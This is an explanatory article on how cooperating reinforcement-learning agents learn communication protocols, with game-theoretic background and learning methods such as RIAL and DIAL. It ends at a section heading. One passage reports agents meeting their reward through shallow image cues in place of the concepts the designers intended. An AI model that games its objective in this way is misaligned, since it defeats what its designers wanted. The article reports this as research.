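# Emergent communication between cooperating reinforcement-learning agents, and whether learned protocols align goals

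## What is an emergent protocol, and what could it mean for agents to be aligned?

Emergent communication is a field of artificial intelligence research that studies how software agents learn to signal to one another when nobody has fixed in advance what the signals mean. The agents learn by trial and error, usually in a task they can only solve together. An emergent protocol is a mapping from what an agent knows to messages, and from messages to actions, which the agents learn from reward without anyone specifying it. In *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, Lazaridou and Baroni (2020) explain that the symbols have no meaning or rules of use when a simulation begins, and acquire both as the agents play. *Emergence, Not Bandwidth* (2026), a paper on teams of simulated robots, sets a narrower test, which requires learning to begin from random settings and arrive at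 a protocol that the receiver can act on. This test is purely behavioural, so a protocol can pass it whether or not the agents understand the messages.

The field takes its basic problem from philosophy. In *Convention* (1969), David Lewis tried to explain how language could rest on convention when nobody had explicitly agreed on it, and he introduced a simple signaling game. Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2024) reviewed 181 publications in *Emergent Language* and credit that game with shaping the computer science that followed. Researchers first used simulations with hand-built agents to study narrow questions. Research increased between 2016 and 2018, when they turned to reinforcement learning. Some hope to learn how human language began, and others want machines that cooperate better with each other and with people.

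Two agents can invent a code and use it to solve a task. Whether such a working protocol is evidence that they understand each other or pursue the same goal depends on what "aligned" means, and the word has at least five meanings in this setting. Distinguishing these meanings requires some formal background.

### Several learners, one reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Its rule for choosing actions is its policy. When there are several agents, each agent's reward depends on what the others do, and the others are learning too. Most work on emergent protocols studies the fully cooperative case, the common-payoff game, in which all agents always receive the same reward.

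Agents with a common payoff don't need messages if each one sees the full state of the world, because a plan computed for the whole team can be split into one rule per agent. Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, therefore combine several agents with partial observation, where each agent receives only a private observation that correlates with the state. They hold that agents have an incentive to communicate only when both conditions are present.

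The standard model of this situation is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defines it as a tuple ⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, T, R, {Ωᵢ}, O, H, γ⟩, written here with Ωᵢ for the observation sets.

- I is a finite set of n agents.
- S is a set of states of the world, with a known starting distribution.
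- Aᵢ is the set of actions open to agent i. A joint action a consists of one action from each agent.
- T(s, a, s′) is the probability that joint action a in state s leads to state s′.
- R(s, a) is the reward, one number for the whole team.
- Ωᵢ is the set of observations that agent i can receive.
- O(o, a, s′) is the probability that the agents jointly observe o after a has led to s′.
- H is the number of steps, and γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards.

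At each step, every agent chooses an action using only its own history hᵢ of past actions and observations. A policy πᵢ maps these histories to actions. The team seeks the set of policies, one per agent, that maximizes the expected sum of discounted rewards. The model represents cooperation only by giving all agents the same reward function R. If each agent instead has its own reward function Rᵢ, the model is more general and the agents' interests may conflict.

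The model can include messages without any new components. In the set-up that Foerster and colleagues use, an agent chooses an action u and a message m at each step. The action affects the environment, while the message is observed by the other agents but has no direct effect on the environment or the reward. So Aᵢ becomes a set of pairs (u, m), and each agent's m is part of the others' next observations. A protocol is then part of the joint policy, and the model has no separate category for language.

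Finding a good joint policy is hard partly because agents cannot see each other's histories, which makes the problem relevant to communication. A single agent with a partial view can summarise its history as a belief about the state. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) explains that this stops working with two agents, because agent i has to predict what agent j will do, which depends on a history that i has never seen. The number of candidate policies also grows very quickly with the number of steps. By Amato's count, an agent with |A| actions and |Ω| observations has |A| raised to the power (|Ω|^H − 1)/(|Ω| − 1) deterministic policies over H steps. With two actions and two observations, an agent has 128 policies at three steps and about 2.1 billion at five. For a team of two, the number of joint policies is the square of these figures.

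A common payoff does not guarantee a good outcome either. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of policies from which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. Every optimal joint policy of a common-payoff game is a Nash equilibrium, but Garrido-Merchán gives a short proof that the reverse is false. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1. They each earn 0 if both choose 0, earn K if both choose 1, and lose P if their choices differ. Both choosing 0 is an equilibrium for any positive P, because an agent that switches to 1 alone makes both lose P. Since K can be arbitrarily large, agents with identical rewards can settle on an outcome arbitrarily far below the best one, even though their interests never conflict.

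The same monograph gives a small example of how private information can lower a team's score. A victim is behind the left or the right door with equal probability. Each of two rescuers receives a private clue that is correct with probability 0.8 and then enters a door. They score 10 if both enter the victim's door and −10 if both enter the empty one, and they receive a penalty if they split up. A planner who saw both clues would average 6. If the rescuers cannot talk and the penalty is 20, they average −0.4 when each follows its own clue, so they do best by ignoring the clues and always entering the same door, which averages 0. With a penalty of only 2, following the clues averages 5.36.

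If the first rescuer can send one message reporting its clue, and both act on it, they never split up, and they average 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 whatever the penalty. That one bit gets them as much as the planner could get. The clues were equally good in both cases, so how much the bit helps depends on the penalty for splitting up. Communication can also add almost nothing. When *Emergence, Not Bandwidth* tested two rigidly coupled simulated humanoids, results with even an ideal channel were within 0.001 of results with no communication.

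### The signalling game and cheap talk

Lewis begins with coordination problems, in which each person must choose according to what they expect the others to choose. Two people want to meet and do not care where, two rowers need a common rhythm, and drivers must all keep to the same side of the road. The last of his eleven opening examples is the choice of a language, where people care little which one they use so long as their neighbours use the same one.

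A signalling game is a special case in which a sender sees a state and sends a signal, and a receiver who sees only the signal acts. Each state has one response that everybody wants, and there are at least as many signals as states. In Lewis's best-known example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) recounts, a sexton can see whether the British troops are staying home, coming by land or coming by sea. He hangs zero, one or two lanterns in the belfry, and Paul Revere, who sees only the lanterns, goes home or rides out with the appropriate warning. With three states and three lantern displays, there are six perfect codes, all with the same payoffs.

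The lanterns are an instance of what economists call cheap talk, which means messages that are free, bind nobody and do not directly enter the payoffs. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, contrasts this with older economic examples, such as a worker who acquires an expensive education to show an employer that he is able. That signal is believable because it is expensive. Free messages can still matter, because talk changes what listeners do and what listeners do changes the payoffs. Farrell and Rabin (1996) make this argument in *Cheap Talk* and call the opposite conclusion a verbal confusion. Likewise, when learning agents have a free channel, a message can change the sender's reward only by changing what the receiver does.

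The smallest signalling game, as described by Garrido-Merchán, illustrates most of the main ideas. The world is in state A or state B, each with probability one half. The sender sees the state, but the receiver does not and must choose an act to match it. Both agents earn 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Without a channel, the receiver has to guess, and both earn 0.5 on average. If the sender has two symbols, each agent has four fixed rules to choose from, which makes sixteen pairs of rules whose average earnings are easy to compute.

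| | Receiver reads 1 as A, 2 as B | Receiver reads 1 as B, 2 as A | Receiver always acts for A | Receiver always acts for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender sends 1 in A, 2 in B | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sender sends 2 in A, 1 in B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sender always sends 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sender always sends 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Two sender-receiver pairs earn 1, using opposite codes. Both are equilibria, and neither has a reward advantage over the other. If the sender from one pair plays with the receiver from the other, they earn 0, which is worse than guessing.

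The four pairs in the bottom right corner are also equilibria. Each is a babbling equilibrium, a stable outcome in which messages carry no information and listeners ignore them. If only the sender changes, and begins to send different symbols in different states, the receiver ignores them and earnings stay at 0.5. If only the receiver changes, and begins to listen, it receives the same symbol every time and earnings again stay at 0.5. Both would have to change at once to earn more. (The other pairs that earn 0.5 are not equilibria, because one agent in each could reach 1 by changing alone.) With any number of states, an equilibrium of a game without a channel remains an equilibrium when a free channel is added, if the sender babbles and the receiver ignores the messages.

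For people, the existence of many possible equilibria is mostly a curiosity. Farrell and Rabin imagine a job applicant, Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low and wants the job that suits her. She can tell the employer in plain English. A private code, with "swordfish" for high ability and "sauerkraut" for low, would work equally well if the employer understood it, and there are "zillions" of other such equilibria. It would also be an equilibrium for the employer to treat whatever she says as noise, an outcome known as babbling. Farrell and Rabin call that outcome absurd, since people who share a language start from the usual meaning of a word and then ask whether to believe the speaker. But this argument depends entirely on the shared language, and agents that learn from scratch have no usual meanings to start from. Farrell and Rabin remark that without knowledge of those meanings,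 babbling might seem the natural outcome.

### Settling on a convention, and passing on what one knows

Two different problems go under the name of coordination, and evidence that agents have solved one is easily taken for evidence about the other.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two friends who want to dine together at Luigi's or Fabio's. Each earns 1 if they meet at either restaurant and 0 if they do not. Both know the same things about the restaurants, so each only needs to know where the other will go. A habit can settle that, and once both always go to Luigi's, they no longer need to discuss it. Revere, however, lacks a fact about the world that no habit can supply. If he always expects the troops by sea, he will be wrong whenever they come by land. Likewise, no habit can earn more than 0.5 in the two-state game without a message.

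Sobel similarly distinguishes signalling one's intentions from signalling private information. Because intentions can also be worth signalling, this distinction qualifies Foerster and colleagues' claim that agents have a reason to communicate only under partial observation. Friends with no settled habit about where to go would benefit from a message such as "I am going to Luigi's", even if both could observe everything. The claim holds better for agents that train together for a long time, since training can establish the habit and leave only private information to communicate.

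A signalling game contains both problems. The sender has a fact that the receiver needs, and the two must settle on one of several equally good codes before the sender can convey it. A restaurant-type task contains only the problem of convention, so agents can score perfectly on it without ever using a communication channel, even if they have one.

Lewis's account of convention, which *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes as still arguably the received view in philosophy, requires more than a stable habit. In the definition reproduced by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a regularity in a group's behaviour is a convention if everyone conforms to it and expects the others to, everyone has roughly the same preferences about the outcomes, and everyone prefers general conformity once nearly all conform. There must also be an alternative that would have served in the same way. All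 this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

Two of these conditions matter for learned protocols. The first is that preferences be similar. Because Lewis includes this in his definition, a convention on his account presupposes roughly common interests and cannot produce them. The second is that participants have certain expectations and common knowledge, and a high score does not show that a pair of trained networks meets this condition. Several philosophers have argued for dropping it. Tyler Burge held that the arbitrariness of a convention lies in the logic of the situation, not in the participants' psychology. Ruth Millikan held that a convention is a pattern that people reproduce largely because of precedent, with no essential role for reasoning. Brian Skyrms showed that in certain signalling games a simple evolutionary process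 almost always produces a working code, and that chance determines which one. Emergent protocols fit these less demanding accounts, but calling them conventions in Lewis's full sense attributes to the agents expectations and common knowledge that nobody has measured.

### Five things that "aligned" may mean

When Lazaridou and Baroni write that agents have "perfectly aligned incentives", they mean that the agents share their reward. A 2024 lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare uses "alignment" more loosely, for the degree to which the sender's and receiver's preferences agree, and notes that communication can be informative when there is some alignment. Writers on AI safety mostly use the word for how well a system fits what its designers wanted. The table distinguishes five senses, using the two rescuers as the example throughout.

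| Sense | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | All agents always receive the same reward | Both rescuers score 10 when both enter the victim's door |
| Shared interpretation | Agents use and read each signal in the same way, whoever is speaking | The first symbol stands for the left door, whichever rescuer sends it |
| Compatibility with strangers | An agent coordinates well with partners from outside its own training | Rescuers from two separate training runs meet at the victim's door |
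| Shared goals | Agents would pursue the same outcomes even in situations where their training did not reward them for it | A fire breaks out, as it never did in training, and both still go for the victim |
| Fit with the designer's intent | Agents do what the designer wanted, beyond what the reward happened to measure | The rescuers track the victim, and not a lamp that always hung by the victim's door in the simulator |

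The experimenter usually chooses to give agents a shared reward. In a Dec-POMDP, the reward function R has no agent index, and in a program, a single line can return the same number to every agent. If these agents then cooperate, their common incentive is an assumption of the experiment, not a finding. A shared reward also doesn't guarantee other kinds of alignment. All sixteen pairs in the two-state table have a common payoff, including the two that earn nothing.

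Full communication does not strictly require identical rewards either. In Farrell and Rabin's example, Sally earns 2 and the employer 1 when she has high ability and gets the demanding job, while she earns 1 and the employer 3 when she has low ability and gets the undemanding one. Their rewards differ, but in each case both prefer the same job for her, so she has no reason to lie. If she wanted the demanding job whatever her ability, the employer would learn nothing from what she said. So even a fully informative code is evidence only that interests agree about the choices at hand.

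Success at a shared task does not guarantee that agents interpret messages the same way. Lazaridou and Baroni describe an experiment by Bouchacourt and Baroni in which one agent held a fruit, the other held two tools, and the pair had to decide which tool suited the fruit better. Either agent could be given either role. The agents learned to use messages effectively, but they used different codes for the same meanings depending on which of them had the fruit. Each learned to send and interpret messages in each role, but the two did not share a single language.

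Agents that understand their training partners may still be unable to communicate with strangers. Two pairs trained separately may each agree completely on what their symbols mean but settle on opposite codes, as in the cells of the two-state table that earn 0. *The Five Ws of Multi-Agent Communication*, a survey by Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), reports that independently trained agents have been unable to understand each other's protocols in practice. Even an agent that could communicate with any stranger would not necessarily share the stranger's goals, just as two business rivals can both speak excellent English and still have conflicting aims.

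Training scores may not reveal whether agents share a goal. One rescuer might learn to go wherever the victim is, while another learns to enter whichever door the symbol names. As long as the symbols are accurate, the two behave alike and score alike. They behave differently when a symbol is wrong and the victim is in plain view, but if that never happened in training, nothing in the training record distinguishes them.

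Agents can do exactly what earns them reward and still not do what their designer intended. In a game described by Lazaridou and Baroni, the sender sees two photographs, one marked as the target, and sends a single symbol. The receiver sees both photographs in random order and has to pick the target. The photographs covered about 500 categories of object, and the designers hoped the agents would develop something like words for "dog" or "car". Bouchacourt and Baroni later tested agents trained on this game with blobs of random noise in place of photographs, and the agents did nearly as well. They were probably comparing shallow visual properties of the two images. A strategy like that, such as comparing average brightness in some patch, might need only two symbols, and the agents didn't need a richer vocabulary to earn the reward.

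## How do agents learn a protocol from reward?

In the two-state game, a pair with a working code earns 1 and a pair without one earns 0.5 on average. The agents aren't told how to develop a code, so a learning rule has to move them toward one through small changes in their behavior. Learning rules differ mainly in how much information the sender gets about its message. Under some, the sender gets only the reward that followed, while under others the training program also computes how a slightly different message would have changed the receiver's response.

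### One lucky match

Q-learning is a standard rule of the simpler kind. An agent keeps an estimate Q(s, u) of the total reward it can expect after taking action u in situation s. After each step it moves the estimate towards what it has just experienced:

Q(s, u) ← Q(s, u) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, u′) − Q(s, u)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next situation, the maximum is over the actions u′ available there, γ is the same discount as in the Dec-POMDP, and α is the step size. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally takes a random one to learn about actions it has neglected.

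The two-state game ends after one step, so the term for future reward drops out and the rule becomes Q ← Q + α(r − Q). The sender has four estimates, one for each combination of state and symbol, and the receiver has four, one for each combination of symbol and act. In this example, all eight start at 0.5 and α = 0.1. The world is in state A, the sender happens to send 1, and the receiver happens to act for A, so both earn 1. The sender's estimate for sending 1 in A and the receiver's estimate for acting for A on symbol 1 both rise to 0.5 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.55. Neither agent has seen the other's estimates, but the shared reward has moved both toward the same code. The next time A comes up, the sender will prefer to send 1 and the receiver will prefer to respond by acting for A.

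The next round can complete this code or break it. Suppose the world is in state B, where the sender has no preference yet. If it sends 2 and the receiver happens to act for B, the pair has a complete code after two rounds. But if it sends 1, the receiver acts for A and both earn 0. The sender's estimate for sending 1 in B drops to 0.45, which helps because the sender will now favour 2 in that state. However, the receiver's estimate for acting for A on symbol 1 drops from 0.55 to 0.495, just below the untouched 0.5 for acting for B. The receiver therefore abandons a correct reading, because it cannot tell that the sender chose the wrong symbol.

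### RIAL: messages as actions

Reinforced inter-agent learning, or RIAL, applies Q-learning to messages as well as to ordinary actions, with a neural network in place of the table. In the version that Foerster and colleagues describe, training goes through these steps:

1. The agent's network takes in the current observation, the messages that other agents sent one step earlier, and the agent's own last action and message. It also keeps a hidden state, which serves as a memory of earlier steps.
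2. The network puts out one set of Q-values for actions and another for messages. With |U| actions and |M| messages, this takes |U| + |M| outputs. Valuing every combination would take |U| × |M|.
3. The agent picks the action and the message with the highest values, except that with probability 0.05 it picks at random.
4. The environment returns a reward, the same for every agent, and the others receive the message at the next step.
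5. The training program adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared error (y − Q)². The target y is r + γ max Q for the next step, calculated with an older copy of the weights that it refreshes every 100 episodes.

Deep Q-learning normally stores old experience and trains on it repeatedly. Foerster and colleagues switched this off because experience with a partner that has since changed its behaviour can be misleading.

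One weakness of RIAL is that, on average, the sender has nothing to learn from until a protocol exists. In the two-state game, both symbols earn 0.5 on average in both states as long as the receiver acts at random. One lucky match shifts the sender's estimates, but over many rounds the lucky and unlucky results cancel out. In an appendix, Foerster and colleagues work this out for a similar game with rewards of +1 and −1, where the sender's expected error is zero for every message until a protocol exists.

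### DIAL: passing the receiver's error back to the sender

Differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL) lets the sender learn from the receiver's error. During training, the sender's network outputs a real number as its message, which goes straight into the receiver's network. The calculations from the sender's observation to the receiver's Q-values then form one smooth chain, so the training program can work out how a small change in the message would have changed the receiver's error. It uses this slope, called the gradient, to adjust the sender's weights.

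The two-state game again shows the difference. Suppose the message m is initially 0 in both states, and the receiver's untrained network happens to value acting for A at 0.5 + 0.1m and acting for B at 0.5 − 0.1m.

- In state A, the receiver acts for A and earns 1. Its estimate of 0.5 was too low. A higher m would have raised it, so the update raises m.
- In state A, the receiver acts for B and earns 0. Its estimate of 0.5 was too high. A higher m would have lowered it, so the update again raises m.
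- In state B, the same reasoning lowers m, whichever act the receiver chooses.

The sender therefore learns as much from a mismatch as from a match, and its messages for the two states start to diverge in the first round. The code the pair learns depends on the slopes of 0.1 and −0.1, which arise by chance from the receiver's starting weights. If both slopes were zero, the receiver would be ignoring the message, the gradient would also be zero, and the sender would learn nothing.

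Foerster and colleagues argue more generally that the gradient from the receiver depends on what the receiver observed and did, so it doesn't cancel out across good and bad results as the sender's own Q-learning error does. RIAL gives the agent an error only for the message it sent, whereas the gradient has a component for every element of the message. Because a message can affect later messages, the gradient can also pass back through several exchanges to train a message whose reward comes much later.

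The real numbers create a problem, because the task allows only discrete messages, such as a single bit. Foerster and colleagues deal with this using a component they call the discretise/regularise unit. It treats the raw message m differently in training and in use:

- In training, it sends logistic(m + noise), where the logistic function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ.
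- In use, it sends 1 if m is above 0, and 0 otherwise.

Without noise, a sender could, for example, use 0.37 to mean one thing and 0.38 to mean another, and rounding would erase the difference. With σ = 2, the value in most of the experiments, a raw message of 0 can easily arrive as 0.12 or 0.88, so it is nearly useless to the receiver. A raw message of 8 arrives above 0.98 even when the noise is two standard deviations in the wrong direction. The sender therefore does best with large positive or negative numbers, which arrive so close to 1 or 0 that rounding hardly changes them. By the paper's calculation, the channel effectively carries one bit when σ is above 2. In the experiments, raw messages stayed bunched around the centre in networks trained without noise, but separated into two groups in networks trained with it.

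RIAL and DIAL can each use separate networks or parameter sharing, in which all agents use copies of one network. The copies can still behave differently, because each has its own observations, memory and identifying index number. Sharing reduces the number of weights to learn. It also means that one network both sends and reads the signals, so every update changes all the agents' behaviour together, and any agreement on what a signal means is between copies of the same network.

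### The switch riddle

The main test in the 2016 paper comes from a puzzle about prisoners. Each day a warden picks one prisoner at random and takes him to a room with a light switch, which he can see and flip. He may also announce that every prisoner has been in the room. They all go free if he is right and die if he is wrong. The prisoners can agree on a plan beforehand, but afterwards they can communicate only through the switch.

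Foerster and colleagues gave the agents a reward of 1 for a correct announcement, −1 for a wrong one and 0 if time ran out. They allowed 4n − 6 days for n prisoners, or six days for three prisoners and ten for four. They reported scores as a share of the reward a prisoner who always knew the true state could earn.

Agents can earn some of this score without communicating. With three prisoners, the chance that all have visited within six days is 540/729, or 0.74, so a prisoner who knew the true state would average 0.74. A prisoner who always makes the announcement on the last day averages 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48, which is 65% of that. With four prisoners and ten days, the same strategy earns 72% of the informed prisoner's average. A score of 70% in this game is therefore poor evidence that the agents are using the switch.

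With three prisoners, RIAL and DIAL both found an optimal policy within 5,000 episodes, with or without shared parameters, and did much better than a network with no channel. DIAL with shared parameters was the fastest. A sample of 1,000 episodes revealed the code it had learned. After the second day, "on" meant two prisoners had visited and "off" meant only one had. A first-time visitor who found the switch on knew he was the third and made the announcement. If he found it off, he turned it on.

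The task was much harder with four prisoners, where there are 4 to the power 354,288 possible joint policies. RIAL with separate networks did no better than agents with no channel. DIAL with shared parameters again did best, but a conference reviewer of Foerster and colleagues' work pointed out that even this version missed the optimum, despite training for about ten times as long. Chen and colleagues put its score at 90% of the all-knowing prisoner's.

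An earlier paper from the same group, *Learning to Communicate to Solve Riddles with Deep Distributed Recurrent Q-Networks* (2016), tested the channel more directly by comparing agents that had a working switch with otherwise identical agents whose switch was disabled. With three prisoners, the two groups scored about the same for roughly 3,500 episodes before their scores diverged, and only the agents with a working switch beat the rule of announcing on the last day. With four prisoners, most runs beat that rule and final scores approached 90% of the maximum, but some runs did not clearly improve on it. The agents in that study could hardly learn the three-prisoner game without shared weights. RIAL and DIAL later learned it with separate networks, so sharing evidently helps a lot in this riddle but is not strictly required.

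The gap between DIAL and RIAL was wider in a game with handwritten digits. Two agents each saw one digit and had to guess the other's after five steps, sending one bit per step. The last bit arrived too late to use, but the other four gave sixteen combinations, enough to encode ten digits. DIAL learned a binary code and reached optimal performance, while RIAL failed to learn the task even though the channel could carry such a code. *Emergence, Not Bandwidth* reports the same kind of failure in simulated robots, which never learned a protocol that their channel could carry.

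### The referential game

Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, used a simpler task with more realistic input. The task was a referential game, in which a message has to single out one item from several. The items were two photographs, and both agents earned 1 if the receiver picked the target and 0 if it did not. The photographs showed 463 kinds of object, with 100 pictures of each, and the sender had a vocabulary of either 10 or 100 symbols. The agents were two networks with no shared weights. Bouchacourt and Baroni later repeated this game with random noise.

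They learned by policy gradient, a method that adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, without estimating Q-values. The specific rule is called REINFORCE. The sender's network gives each symbol m a probability π(m | x), where x is what the sender sees, and the sender draws a symbol at random according to these probabilities. Training then changes the weights θ by

α · r · ∇ log π(m | x),

where the last factor is the direction in θ that makes the chosen symbol more likely. The receiver's choice of photograph gets the same treatment. If a sender in the two-state game starts with even odds, one match with α = 0.1 raises the probability of the symbol it used from 0.5 to about 0.525, and the receiver's probability of the matching act goes up by the same amount. After a mismatch r is 0 and nothing changes. In practice researchers often subtract the recent average reward from r, so that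 a result below average makes the chosen symbol less likely.

The agents played 50,000 training games. Lazaridou and colleagues tried two sender designs, a generic network and one built to compare the two images feature by feature. The feature-comparing sender succeeded in 100% of test games in all four configurations and the generic one in 99%, while guessing would have succeeded in half. In a harder version, the sender and receiver saw different pictures of the same kinds of object, such as a Chihuahua and a Boston terrier when the target was a dog. The feature-comparing sender still reached 100%, and the generic one reached 92% or 98% depending on the vocabulary.

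These almost identical scores came from very different codes. In the original version, the generic sender used only two symbols, even when it had 100 available. The feature-comparing sender used 38 or 58 of the 100. The game shows that two separate networks can learn a working code about real photographs from shared success alone, but you can't tell from the success rate which code they learned.

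### Making symbols differentiable

REINFORCE works poorly when messages get long. In *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games* (Havrylov and Titov, 2017), the sender could use strings of up to 14 symbols from a vocabulary of 10,000, and the receiver had to find the target among 128 photographs. With so many possible strings, a reward for one gives only a very noisy estimate of how to improve the sender.

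A gradient from the receiver would help, as it does in DIAL, but a choice between separate symbols has no slope. A small change in the probabilities either changes the chosen symbol or does nothing. The Gumbel-softmax relaxation gets around this by replacing the chosen symbol with a blend of all of them. Symbol k gets the weight

wₖ = exp((log pₖ + gₖ)/τ) / Σᵢ exp((log pᵢ + gᵢ)/τ),

where pₖ is its probability, gₖ is random noise from a Gumbel distribution, and τ is a temperature. At a low temperature nearly all the weight goes to one symbol, so the blend comes close to an ordinary random draw. Because the weights change smoothly with the probabilities, gradients can pass through them.

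Blends carry more information than symbols, which causes the same problem as DIAL's real numbers. When Havrylov and Titov trained on blends and tested on symbols, success dropped by up to 20%. To avoid this, they used a "straight-through" version, which sends the single symbol with the largest weight but calculates the gradient as if it had sent the blend. This gradient is inexact, but after 400 updates it pointed in broadly the right direction more than 99% of the time. REINFORCE usually needed five times as many updates, but it did better when messages were only one symbol long.

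*Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations* (2017) used blends of symbols throughout training and discrete symbols only in testing. *An In-Depth Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning* (Vanneste, Vanneste and colleagues, 2023) applied the straight-through idea to DIAL's noisy unit, so that the receiver gets real bits and can start learning to read them from the beginning.

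### What the methods assume

| Method | What the sender learns from | What training requires |
|---|---|---|
| RIAL | The reward that followed its message | The same reward for both agents, and partners that learn together |
| REINFORCE | The reward that followed its message | The same as RIAL |
| DIAL | The receiver's error, passed back through a noisy channel | The same as RIAL, plus access to the receiver's gradients |
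| Straight-through Gumbel-softmax | The receiver's error, passed back through an approximate choice of symbol | The same as DIAL |

In all of these experiments, the agents shared one reward. In the two-state trace, a single match strengthened both halves of the code only because it rewarded both agents. If the sender had received a reward of 1 for a mismatch instead, the update would have taught it to avoid the symbol that the receiver was learning to read.

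The agents also learned together, each adapting to its partner. DIAL relies on centralised training with decentralised execution. The training program can use information from all the agents, including their observations and the insides of their networks, but in use each agent has only its own observations and the messages it receives. Foerster and colleagues suggest that this would suit robots that train in a simulator. RIAL with separate networks doesn't need this central access, because each agent treats the other as part of its environment.

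How much a learned protocol reveals about cooperation depends partly on whether the channel is continuous or discrete. Lazaridou and Baroni argue that a continuous channel turns the agents into a single large network, and that the discrete bottleneck is what makes a simulation genuinely multi-agent. A reviewer of Foerster and colleagues' paper had a similar worry, noting that people who work in teams do not have shared memories.

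In DIAL, the gradient that trains a message comes from the errors of the agents that receive it, not from the sender's own reward. The sender becomes informative because training adjusts its messages to make the receiver's estimates more accurate. With RIAL or REINFORCE, the sender has to learn from its own reward that informative messages increase that reward. A code learned this way is therefore better evidence that two learners can arrive at cooperation by themselves, although the experimenter has still designed the task to reward cooperation.

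### The methods in use now

Few researchers would now choose RIAL or DIAL in their original form for a large problem. *SCALE-COMM* (2026) groups them with other early methods that work in small cooperative settings but scale poorly to changing or high-dimensional environments. Their training arrangement, centralised training with decentralised execution, is still widely used. Chen and colleagues call it the dominant framework for learned communication, and Wittner's review of 29 publications, *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), finds it the most common.

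The biggest change has been in who communicates with whom. In early systems, every agent typically sent its messages to all the others, which uses more resources and becomes noisy as teams grow. Wittner finds that recent work favours attention and graphs. With attention, a sender attaches a short label to its message, and each receiver gives more weight to messages whose labels match what it needs. Graphs restrict messages to certain links, often between neighbours. Wittner concludes that no single method is best for every problem.

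These newer systems still use DIAL's central idea. In *Learning to Communicate Locally for Large-Scale Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2026), agents exchange messages with their neighbours in four rounds before they move. Training does not specify what a message should contain, and messages improve only through gradients from the action errors of the agents that receive them. Central training is not always necessary. The system in *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Under Constrained Communications* (2026) trains without a central controller or privileged observations, and matched or beat strong centrally trained systems on simulated combat, football and robot control.

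Both REINFORCE and Gumbel-softmax are still used to train senders in referential games. *VQEL* (2025) describes REINFORCE as widely used because it is simple, but unstable, and says that Gumbel-softmax often performs better but introduces approximations during training. *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* (2025) uses the straight-through version of Gumbel-softmax because the number of possible messages makes REINFORCE either slow or noisy. *CtD* (2026) uses Gumbel-softmax as one of its two baselines, and the other rounds off continuous messages.

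*Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (November 2026) still trains its speakers with REINFORCE, but caps the size of each update on the view that updates would otherwise be too noisy. Many studies also add a bonus for using a variety of symbols, so that the sender keeps experimenting. The paper's main model did not need the bonus, but one comparison model needed it to reach acceptable success rates reliably. When that comparison model also learned by imitation, its speakers ended up using a single symbol for everything, and success fell to chance.

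## Why does learning often end with an unused channel?

Agents in the two-state game earn twice as much reward with a code as by babbling, yet training often leaves agents in games like this babbling. Neither agent can increase its reward by changing its behaviour alone. Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019) call this a joint exploration problem in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*. Each agent has to try a behaviour that increases the reward only if the other happens to be trying the matching one.

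### Why neither agent has a reason to start

Suppose the sender in the two-state game sends symbol 1 with probability p_A in state A and p_B in state B. The receiver acts for A with probability q₁ after symbol 1 and q₂ after symbol 2. Adding up the cases gives the payoff that both can expect:

J = ½ + ½ (p_A − p_B)(q₁ − q₂)

The first bracket is zero when the messages carry no information about the state, and the second is zero when the receiver ignores them. The slopes that a learner would follow are

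∂J/∂p_A = ½ (q₁ − q₂) and ∂J/∂q₁ = ½ (p_A − p_B).

Each agent's slope depends only on how the other agent behaves. If both brackets are zero, both slopes are zero and neither agent learns. Small steps away from zero also barely raise the payoff, which is 0.505 when both brackets are 0.1 and still only 0.625 when both are 0.5.

In this game the agents should eventually learn to use the channel. If chance makes both brackets slightly positive, both slopes are positive too, and each agent's progress strengthens the other's incentive to continue. But early progress is so slow that it can look like failure. In *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, the learned senders effectively used a single symbol for roughly the first 2 million training steps, and one channel's success rate rose from 0.38 early on to 0.98 by 13 million steps.

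In other tasks babbling is stable. Eccles and colleagues point out that this happens when there is a single best way to act without communicating. Suppose state A now comes up 70% of the time. A receiver that ignores the messages should always act for A, which earns 0.7 on average. The sender starts to develop a code in which it sends 1 for state A and 2 for state B with probability c, and the wrong symbol the rest of the time. When the receiver sees symbol 2, it should act for B only if 0.3c is greater than 0.7(1 − c), which requires c to be above 0.7. If c is 0.6, the messages carry some information, but the receiver still does best to ignore them, so the sender gains nothing by making its code more accurate.

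The bonus that many researchers add to keep the sender experimenting makes this worse by pulling c back towards 0.5. Both agents in this example always receive the same reward, so an unused channel is poor evidence that agents have conflicting interests.

### Proofs about a simple learning rule

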